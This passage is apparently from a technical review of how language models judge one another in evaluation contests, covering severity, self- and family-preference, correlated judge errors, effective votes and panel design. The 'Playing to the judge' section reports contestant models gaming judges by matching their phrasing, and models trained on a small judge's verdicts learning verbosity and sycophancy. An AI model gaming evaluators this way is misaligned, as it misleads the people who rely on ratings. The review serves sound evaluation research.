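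One remedy is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Any systematic preference then comes from length or wording, so c can be estimated. This works for empty elaboration, but a policy memo is harder to lengthen without changing its quality.

OSCAR can estimate a judge's length preference slightly better because it rates models rather than single answers, and each model's answers vary in length from question to question. But a model may write more on the questions where it has more to contribute, and OSCAR could then count the judge's preference for better answers as a preference for longer ones.

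### Severity

When judges give marks instead of choosing between answers, they can also differ in severity. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to language models, handles this by giving each judge a severity α_j:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mark } m)}{P(\text{mark } m-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_m$$

Here θ_n is the quality of answer n, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on criterion i, and τ_m is how hard it is to get mark m instead of the mark below. Raising a judge's severity by 1 divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same approach to human and model ratings of summaries.

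Correcting for judges' severity matters most when judges mark different sets of answers, since a model that happens to get severe judges would otherwise rank too low. If every judge marks every answer, severity affects all the models about equally. This may explain why the correction barely changed the ranking in Agents-as-Peers, where each judge skipped only its own answers.

The formula also assumes that a judge is equally severe on every criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments for hate speech and compared their use of the scale with people's. The models and people ranked the comments similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but the models needed much stronger evidence than people did before reporting dehumanisation or calls for violence. A single severity number per model cannot correct this difference, because it varies by criterion.

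### Playing to the judge

A contestant can exploit a judge's habits without improving the answer, by adding features the judge tends to reward, such as length, formatting, confident language or phrases from the marking criteria. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a change that matched the judge's phrasing raised a system's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no real improvement in its reasoning.

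Contestants may learn these tactics through training, even if nobody intends it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, began to write very long replies, repeat details and agree too much. Adding filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tactics but led to new ones. The tactics worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was not used in the training.

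OSCAR would correct for some of this because it has a term for length, but it has none for formatting or tone. A correction based on past contests could also fail if contestants change their style. Using several judges helps when their habits differ, although *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which groups of automatic scorers could still be exploited, partly because they made the same errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites evidence that human judges, like models trained on human preferences, can favour a convincing answer over a correct one.

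### Preferences that all the judges share

Suppose four of five judges consistently prefer the more polished policy memo, and the fifth prefers the better-argued one. If these two criteria rank the memos in opposite orders, the sensitivity model will rate the memos by polish, give the four judges high sensitivities and treat the fifth judge's verdicts as noise. If all five prefer polish, their verdicts will fit the ratings even better, and the data will contain no sign of the bias.

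Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. BT-σ can give a consistent minority more weight than a noisy majority, but without known answers it cannot distinguish a correct minority from a consistent majority with a shared bias.

Yu and colleagues tested a related case by adding a source of verdicts that always favoured a fixed group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole original panel. The rank correlation between their statistical model's rankings before and after the addition was 0.17 on Chatbot Arena, 0.23 on MT-Bench and 0.62 on UltraFeedback. On the dataset with 45 models it was −0.33, so the ranking partly reversed. The statistical model with sensitivities alone did worse on the first three datasets and about equally badly on the fourth.

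A tester can detect a shared preference for the first position by swapping the order of the answers, and a shared preference for length by varying the length of the same content. To detect a shared preference for persuasive but false arguments, the tester must already know which arguments are false.

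## Judges that favour their own answers

A rating is circular if its only support is the judgement of the models being rated, or of models like them. This can happen in three ways:

- Judges mark their own answers, or those of closely related models, too generously.
- Different judges make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.
- The only check on the ratings is a comparison with other models' verdicts.

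A rating by model judges is not circular if other evidence supports it, such as people's marks for a sample of the same answers.

Favouritism is the easiest of these faults to measure, because a tester can compare the score a model gives its own answer with the scores several other models give it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, usually those from the same developer.

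### Telling favouritism from quality and leniency

A model that rates its own answers above its rivals' may simply have written better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) checks this using mathematics, factual knowledge and code questions with known answers. It calls self-preference harmful if the judge's own answer is worse and legitimate if it is better. Models that answered well also judged more accurately, and stronger models often favoured their own answers because those answers were better.

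Open questions have no known answers, so a tester has to compare judges with each other. Suppose that judge j's mark for model m's answer is

$$s_{jm} = q_m + g_j + b_{jm}$$

where q_m is the quality of the answer, g_j is the judge's general leniency and b_jm is any extra favour this judge shows this model. Take two models that mark each other:

| Judge | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
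| B | 7 | 7 |

Model A gives its own answer 8 and model B's answer 6, while B gives both answers 7. A may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and may mark it higher than B does because A is more lenient. Subtracting B's gap between the two answers from A's gap, (8 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 2, cancels both quality and leniency. If the judges favour only themselves, these 2 points are their combined favouritism, but the four marks aren't enough to work out each model's share. That would take marks from an impartial third judge. If that judge gave A's answer 7 and B's answer 6, A's answer would be better by 1 point, so each model would be favouring itself by 1 point.

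Many studies only compare the marks a judge gives its own answers with the marks it gives others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that this mixes favouritism with quality, because a judge's own answers may be better. They use reference judgements as a stand-in for an answer's true quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses marks from an independent third party, such as human experts, for the same purpose. With nine judges and more than 5,000 answers, it found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers higher scores than the answers' quality explained.

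*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the simple comparison can mislead. The study used four families of older open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

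Each comparison has one point to share between the two answers. The table gives the average share, in percent, that each family received:

| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Simple gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi show the same amount of favouritism on the corrected gap, which compares different judges' support for the same family. The simple gap compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three, and it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. But the simple gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry ratings, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

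Leniency cancels out in this experiment because the judges choose between answers, but it matters when they give marks. *Re-Search* (2026), in which models play a questioning game about research papers, used three judges from different families. One, Gemma-4-31B, rated every player about 1.2 points above the other judges, so its high marks for its own family were mostly leniency. The judges' preference for their own families was only 0.17 to 0.33 points. A Qwen judge ranked its own family last, though it too marked that family more favourably than the other judges did.

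*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a different test for yes-or-no verdicts. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google voted on whether an AI reviewer had found an error planted in a scientific paper. If family made no difference, the judge from the reviewer's own family should have been outvoted in a third of the two-to-one splits. It was outvoted in 25.2% of 107 splits on astrophysics papers and 23.2% of 108 on machine-learning papers. Favouritism would make that judge the lone "yes" more often and the lone "no" less often, so these totals, which combine the two, are only weak evidence about it.

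### Favouring a style without recognising the author

Comparing judges' ratings of the same answer doesn't show whether a judge favours its own answers because they are its own or because they are in a familiar style. A judge that gives higher ratings to answers with headings and bullet points will favour any model that uses them, and will appear to favour its own answers if it writes that way too. The effect on a rating is much the same in both cases, but the remedy differs, because hiding the author's name can only help if the judge is responding to the name.

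*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave the best-known early evidence that models favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. The models tested could often pick out their own text, and they preferred it to text from other models and from people. Fine-tuning a model to change how well it recognised its own text also changed how much it preferred that text, which suggests that recognition was one cause of the preference. Swapping the authorship labels on the texts reversed some models' preferences.

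Self-preference can also arise without any recognition. In a discussion of the 2024 finding, one reader suggested imagining a judge that answers a subjective question itself and then checks whether the other answer matches. Suppose a model would choose option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, while a rival does the reverse. A second copy of the first model would agree with the first copy on

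$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of such questions, and with the rival on only 32%. Two honest human experts would show the same pattern, since each would write the answer they thought best and then find it convincing.

A related explanation is that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each answer. The typical probability per token (a word or part of a word) was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family, against 25% for other families' answers. An answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher with a judge from its own family, and about 12% higher once the researchers accounted for these probabilities.

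This does not prove that predictability causes the preference. Something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing to a related model, and predictable answers might also really be better. Testing this would require making answers more or less predictable without changing their quality. A measure of how similar the answers were in meaning and general style explained almost none of the preference, although it would have missed details such as formatting.

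Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters rate the same stories. A judge's own character affected its scores more than its relation to the author did, and judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author belonged to their own family.

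### How large the preference is

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to a medical information service. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the models' names.

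The main measure is the average place the seven other judges gave an answer minus the place its author gave it. If the others put an answer fifth on average and its author put it third, the measure is 2. Quality cancels out because everyone is ranking the same answer, and leniency cancels out because each judge must give every place from first to eighth exactly once.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models did this, including some whose answers were among the weakest. The preference remained when the judges ranked answers without the five criteria. It was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, perhaps because another model, playing the patient, wrote half of each conversation.

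A shift of 1.22 places out of eight would matter a lot if one contestant judged the whole contest, but much less if all eight judged and favoured themselves equally. Each model would then gain 1.22 places in its own ranking and lose an average of 0.17 places in each of the other seven, which cancels out. Ansari and colleagues found that the size of the preference varied substantially between judges, so the effects would not fully cancel, and the models that favoured themselves most would gain.

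The study compares models' judgments with those of other models, not with doctors' judgments. It therefore shows that models disagree with other models about their own answers, but not whose ranking is closer to the truth. However, it is unlikely that all eight models were right about their own answers and the other models underrated them.

*Self-preference of AI judges*, published on 30 September 2026 by the team behind Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), compares AI judges with human voters. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year, each a pair of answers on which a user had voted. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models more than the voters did. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Much of that disagreement could be noise, because each battle has only one vote.

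Han and Kim also measured family preference among their five judges, none of which had written any of the answers. For battles between a developer's model and someone else's, they calculated how much better the developer's model did with the judge than with human voters. The table shows the difference in percentage points for three of the five developers:

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
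|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developers' models over those of the other four developers, by 17.3, 12.9 and 19.3 points on average. Haiku favoured the other developers' models by 13.6 points, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI. The preferences were large enough to affect the ranking. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

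These figures probably overstate family preference. Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's models almost as much as Google's own Flash-Lite did, so most of Flash-Lite's preference for them may be a taste the two judges share. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models far more than any Anthropic judge did. Comparing the Anthropic judges with the two outside judges does not help much, because those two differ by more than 35 points on Anthropic's models.

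*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, makes a stricter comparison. It calculates how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges to remove preferences that models generally share but people don't. On this measure, one judge favoured English answers from a related model, Llama 3 70B, by 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.8).

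Models can also overrate their own work compared with people's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI described giving recent models tasks drawn from the group's own research. The models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for any contest that includes human answers, but the finding alone doesn't show whether a model favours its own work or AI-written work in general. Asking a model from another developer to compare the same two pieces would help show which.

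### Dropping a model's marks for itself

The simplest remedy is to ignore the marks that models give themselves, as Agents-as-Peers does. Margalit and colleagues found that models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a factual test with known answers, had a correlation of 0.904 with the marks they received from other models and 0.538 with the marks they gave themselves.

Family preference remains, because a model's relatives are still on the panel. If n models take part, m of them come from one developer, and each judge gives its relatives b extra points, then dropping self-marks still leaves each of that developer's models with an average bonus of

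$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}\, b$$

A developer with only one entry gains nothing from judges that favour models by their own developer. In League of LLMs, OpenAI had three of the eight models, so two of the seven judges marking each of them were also OpenAI models. A bonus of 3.5 points from each of those two judges would have raised the model's average by 1 point. In Agents-as-Peers, no developer had more than two of the twelve models, so the same bonus would have raised an average by at most about 0.3 points. The remedy therefore works well in a large contest with many developers and poorly in a small one dominated by a few.

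### Hiding the names

In their main test, Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names and told the judges not to try to identify who wrote each answer, but every judge still favoured itself. Hiding the names did not reduce this bias, since self-preference fell slightly, by an average of 0.094 places, when they repeated the judging of 200 questions with the names shown.

A judge may favour its own answers even when names are hidden. It may recognise an author by its style, as Margalit and colleagues acknowledge could happen in their test. It may also prefer an answer because it agrees with it or finds its wording familiar, without knowing who wrote it. Hiding names still makes sense because they can affect marks in other ways, such as through a model's reputation.

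A tester can also alter the answers themselves so that a judge is less likely to recognise its own. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that small alterations can reduce self-preference and make judges more accurate, though some kinds don't help. This is easier to do with a factual answer than with a condolence letter, because the letter's wording is much of what the judge is supposed to assess. Disguising the author also doesn't help when a judge prefers its own answer because it agrees with the content.

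### Excluding the judge's relatives

Auto-Arena excludes judges from the same model families as the contestants. This removes family preference, but different contestants then face different panels, which can introduce a larger error than the one it removes.

Leaving out the judge from each contestant's own family can skew a ranking if some judges are more lenient than others. In *Re-Search*, one of the three judges marks everyone 1.2 points higher than the other two do. With the family judge left out, the lenient judge's relatives are marked by the two strict judges, while a strict judge's relatives are marked by one strict and one lenient judge. The strict judges' relatives therefore average 0.6 points higher for the same quality, a gap about two to four times the family preference measured in the paper. *Re-Search* also leaves out the family judge, but it avoids this problem by comparing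 each player's scores in two versions of the game, since a judge's leniency affects both scores equally. A contest that ranks models against each other would need to correct for leniency first, or ask judges to choose between answers instead of marking them.

Another option is to keep judges that are related to the contestants but balance the panel, so that every contestant's family has one judge. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a balanced panel with one in which a judge was related to only one of the two contestants changed the result in 18.5% of comparisons. Balancing the panel removes most of the advantage but not all, because some families favour themselves more than others. Based on the corrected gaps in their experiment, Gemma would gain about 2.1 percentage points from having one judge in four from its own family, and Llama about 0.9.

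### Using judges from outside the contest

A judge from outside the contestants' model families may still prefer some developers' styles to others. Luna, for example, strongly preferred Anthropic's models. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba, which had no judges on the panel, lower than human voters did. In a contest between the leading models, an outside judge may also be weaker than the contestants and miss more errors in their answers.

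A tester could accept a result only if judges from two developers agree on it, instead of trusting one outside judge. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the 23 pairs of models for which human voters had a clear favourite. On average, 80% of the clear results from a single judge matched the voters' choice, compared with 90% of the results on which two judges agreed.

The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna's clear results were no better than chance when it judged alone. When it had to agree with Haiku or with Flash-Lite, seven of the eight remaining results were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other removed no mistakes, because each made only one and it was the same one.

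## Judges that share the same errors

A panel reduces mistakes only if its members make different ones. If nine judges each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all nine always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Real panels fall between these two cases, and in recent measurements they were closer to the single judge.

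### Counting independent votes

Suppose n judges mark the same answer. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error in their average mark then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With independent errors, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With correlated errors, it never falls below ρσ². As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) puts it, averaging removes the judges' noise but stops at what they share. The panel is therefore only as accurate as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

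$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, effective votes. A hundred such judges would have 2.24, and no number of them could exceed 1/0.44, or 2.27.

The formula applies to one answer at a time, but a rating draws on hundreds. Errors that the judges share can still cancel out across questions if they favour each model about equally often. In that case, adding questions helps more than adding judges for the same number of verdicts. Nine judges giving 900 verdicts on 100 questions provide about 200 effective votes, while one equally accurate judge could give 900 verdicts on 900 different questions. However, that judge's own habits would affect the whole ranking. If the shared errors usually favour the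 same model, adding judges or questions will not correct them.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this kind of correction against the actual accuracy of panels of repeated votes from one model. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Predictions that used a correlation estimated from the same votes were off by 0.8 and 0.4 points.

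### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges and put the average of the 36 results into the formula.

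The same judges also took two similar tests (SNLI and AlphaNLI) and RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The table's last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently.

| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
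|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In the main test, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference to the correlation between the judges' errors, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

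Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. All nine judges got the same 51 pairs wrong in the main test, but 36 of those were among the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Disagreement among people cannot explain the RewardBench result, however, and the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

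Kohli also estimates that ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tests. That comparison favors people because their majority defines the correct answer, so the majority can never be wrong.

Correlations can be higher when models estimate numbers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they count as about 1.2 independent votes. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of any correlation between forecasters comes from surprising events, which they all get wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 for rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

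### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Judges may be wrong on the same questions because some questions are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to a multiple-choice exam. After they accounted for each question's difficulty, the correlations between models shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

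But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that exposes it will just look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other developers, which got different questions wrong.

Kohli used disagreement among people as a separate measure of difficulty. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one in the main test, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. The result is better evidence of shared blind spots, though the questions that divide people may not be the ones that models find hard.

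Judges may share an error because they have the same blind spot or because the question is too hard for every available judge. The majority is wrong in either case, so the effective number of votes is low. Adding a different judge could correct the error in the first case but not in the second.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The figure was higher for more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and also found that the more accurate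 ones made more similar mistakes.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the same two collections of answers that Kim and colleagues used, so question difficulty may explain part of that result. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main cause. Both studies are from 2025, and the evidence for a continuing trend is weaker. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word choices, such as naming a language or a dance. Newer models from the same developer gave more conventional answers, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when small and flagship models were separated.

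More similar errors don't necessarily mean more shared errors, because better models make fewer errors overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each have an error rate of 30% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong 15.3% of the time. If their error rates fall to 10% but the correlation rises to 0.6, both are wrong 6.4% of the time. However, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 64% of the time, up from 51%. A panel of better models can therefore be more accurate overall but worse at catching the errors that remain.

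Shared errors also favour some contestants over others, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a contestant will mark it as correct. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. All nine judges in that experiment gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, so the effect isn't limited to related models.

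Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge overestimated models weaker than itself and underestimated stronger ones. Weaker judges could therefore understate the best model's lead when top models are compared.

### Why agreement proves little

Two judges can give similar marks because they both recognise quality or because they make the same errors. Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between judges' marks in Agents-as-Peers, and both causes may contribute to it. With 11 judges marking each answer, putting 0.61 into the formula for effective votes would give 1.55, but the formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their marks.

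Suppose quality, shared error and individual error are unrelated and together account for all the variation in the marks. A correlation of 0.61 means that quality and shared error account for 61% between them. It doesn't show how that 61% divides:

| Quality | Shared error | Individual error | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0% | 39% | 0 | 11 |
| 30% | 31% | 39% | 0.44 | 2.03 |
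| 0% | 61% | 39% | 0.61 | 1.55 |

Eleven independent judges could give the same marks as a panel that responds only to a shared error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point about yes-or-no decisions and concludes that estimating the error correlation requires cases with known answers.

Other methods that infer accuracy from agreement have the same problem as the sensitivity models. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), one such method gave high accuracy ratings to four systems that read company filings, and it would have done so even if all four had shared an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows more generally that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

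One such assumption is that two opposite claims cannot both be true. Gorbett and colleagues ask models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error that can be detected without an answer key. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, this check cannot detect their error, because a correct model also accepts one claim and rejects the other.

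### Giving more weight to the consensus

AutoBench weights judges in proportion to their own scores, but this changes little. If twelve models average 3.75, a model scoring 4.5 has a weight of 0.100 and one scoring 3.0 has 0.067, compared with 0.083 under equal weights.

A steeper rule could raise each score to some power before calculating the weights. This would help if high scorers were much better judges, but it could also amplify a taste that several models share. Suppose twelve models write equally good answers, each worth 3.5 points. Five of the models write in a polished style and give polished answers an extra point. If W is their combined weight, polished answers score 3.5 + W and the others score 3.5. The higher scores increase the five models' weight, which raises their scores again. Repeating the calculation until the weights settle gives these results:

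| Power | Weight of a 4.5-point model relative to a 3-point model | Final combined weight of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 1 | 42% |
| 1 (AutoBench) | 1.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 62% |
| 10 | 58 | 87% |

With a power of 10, a minority's taste dominates the ranking and gives polished answers an undeserved lead of 0.87 points. The weights still settle, so the ranking would look stable. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoBench could become an "echo chamber" in which models reinforce each other's weaknesses.

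Weighting judges by their measured accuracy avoids this loop but does little about correlated errors. Kohli found that neither this nor a standard method that estimates accuracy from the verdicts alone closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one on any test. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. *From Many Voices to One* models the correlations together with influences such as length, to separate them from quality. Kohli reports that this method reduces errors by up to 25%, but it still requires assumptions about which of the judges' shared tendencies reflects quality.

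### When a panel is still worth having

Panels have beaten single judges in several experiments, including AutoBench's. Kohli cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Their finding is compatible with Kohli's results, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best one.

Without known answers, nobody can be sure which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge in Kohli's main test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. Using a panel is a reasonable way to guard against choosing a poor judge, and it limits the influence of any one judge's biases.

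Combining several judges' marks is less useful for beating the best available judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median mark did not clearly beat the best judge on any of seven sets of graded tasks. In 82 of 83 cases where a separate decision model was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer, though some of the reference marks could themselves be wrong.

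### Choosing the members

Picking judges from different developers, as is usually advised, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three pairs with the highest correlations each combined judges from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions.

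Gorbett and colleagues found a clearer difference in correlation, but little practical benefit from pairing models of different families. They used two methods to read the judgements of 15 open models from the models' internal activations. With one method, such pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

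Judges' accuracy probably matters more than how weakly their errors are correlated. Two judges with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.36 are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering one judge's error rate to 15% has about the same effect.

Among judges of similar accuracy, it helps to choose ones that produce text differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates this difference by compressing two models' responses to the same prompt together. The combined file is smaller if the responses have a similar structure. Tieman and Markou shuffle the text to estimate the effect of length and character frequency, then subtract that effect. The measure needs no correct answers, so a contest with open-ended questions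 could use it.

Researchers measured variety among 38 models using their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested panels of five on other questions with known answers. Panels chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for randomly chosen panels of equally accurate models. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning helped less.

There is little reason to use many more than five judges. In Kohli's main test, an average group of five had 1.96 effective votes, and the most varied group of five had 2.17, almost as many as the full panel of nine. Removing a single judge from the full panel made it more accurate in six of the nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

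## Questions written by the contestants

Even perfect judges would produce a misleading rating if the questions were a poor sample of what the rating claims to measure. In these contests, the models being rated write the questions. This can go wrong in at least four ways, shown here for a contest over policy memos:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The question suits its author | A model that is strong on tax law asks only about tax | Raises the author |
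| The question nearly repeats another | Six models all ask about rent control | Gives one skill extra weight |
| The question is hard only because it is vague | "How should the city improve?" | The judge's reading of the question decides who wins |
| The question separates only weak models | "Name two effects of a sugar tax" | Adds nothing about the order of the leaders |

### SKATE

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six models set each other questions about code. Each question is a short Python program, and solvers have to predict what it prints without running it. The game has 50 rounds:

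1. Each model writes a program and nine wrong answers. It has three attempts to produce an acceptable question.
2. A computer runs the program to find the right answer and rejects any program that crashes.
3. Software rejects the question if it is too similar to one the same author has already asked.
4. Every model, including the author, answers every remaining question many times. Each time it sees the right answer and three of the wrong ones in random order. Its score is the share of its choices that are right.

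On each question, the model with the higher score wins, but a difference below 0.05 counts as a draw. The results go into TrueSkill, a rating system that gives each model an estimate of its skill and a margin of uncertainty. Every model's estimate starts at 25, and surprising results change it most.

Claude Sonnet 4 finished first with 30.7. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (25.7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7) and GPT-4o (24.1) were close together, as were Claude Haiku 3 (21.8) and Claude Haiku 3.5 (21.7). The order was similar to that on MMLU-Pro (rank correlation 0.92), but six models are too few for this to mean much.

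A model gets no direct credit for stumping the others. But its answers to its own questions count, so it gains from asking questions that it can answer and its rivals can't. The models were told to aim for such questions.

### What running the code settled

A program that runs without error and involves no randomness has only one output, however confusing the program looks. So when all six models in SKATE failed to predict a program's output, the question must have been hard rather than just vague. When every model answers an open-ended question poorly, a judge has to work out whether the question was hard or vague.

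The computer also supplied the correct answers, so a model's questions were usable even if it couldn't answer them reliably itself. This mattered most for Haiku 3.5, which wrote no question that it could answer correctly more than 55% of the time. In an open-ended contest, a model like this might supply a bad reference answer, and the judge would have to notice the error.

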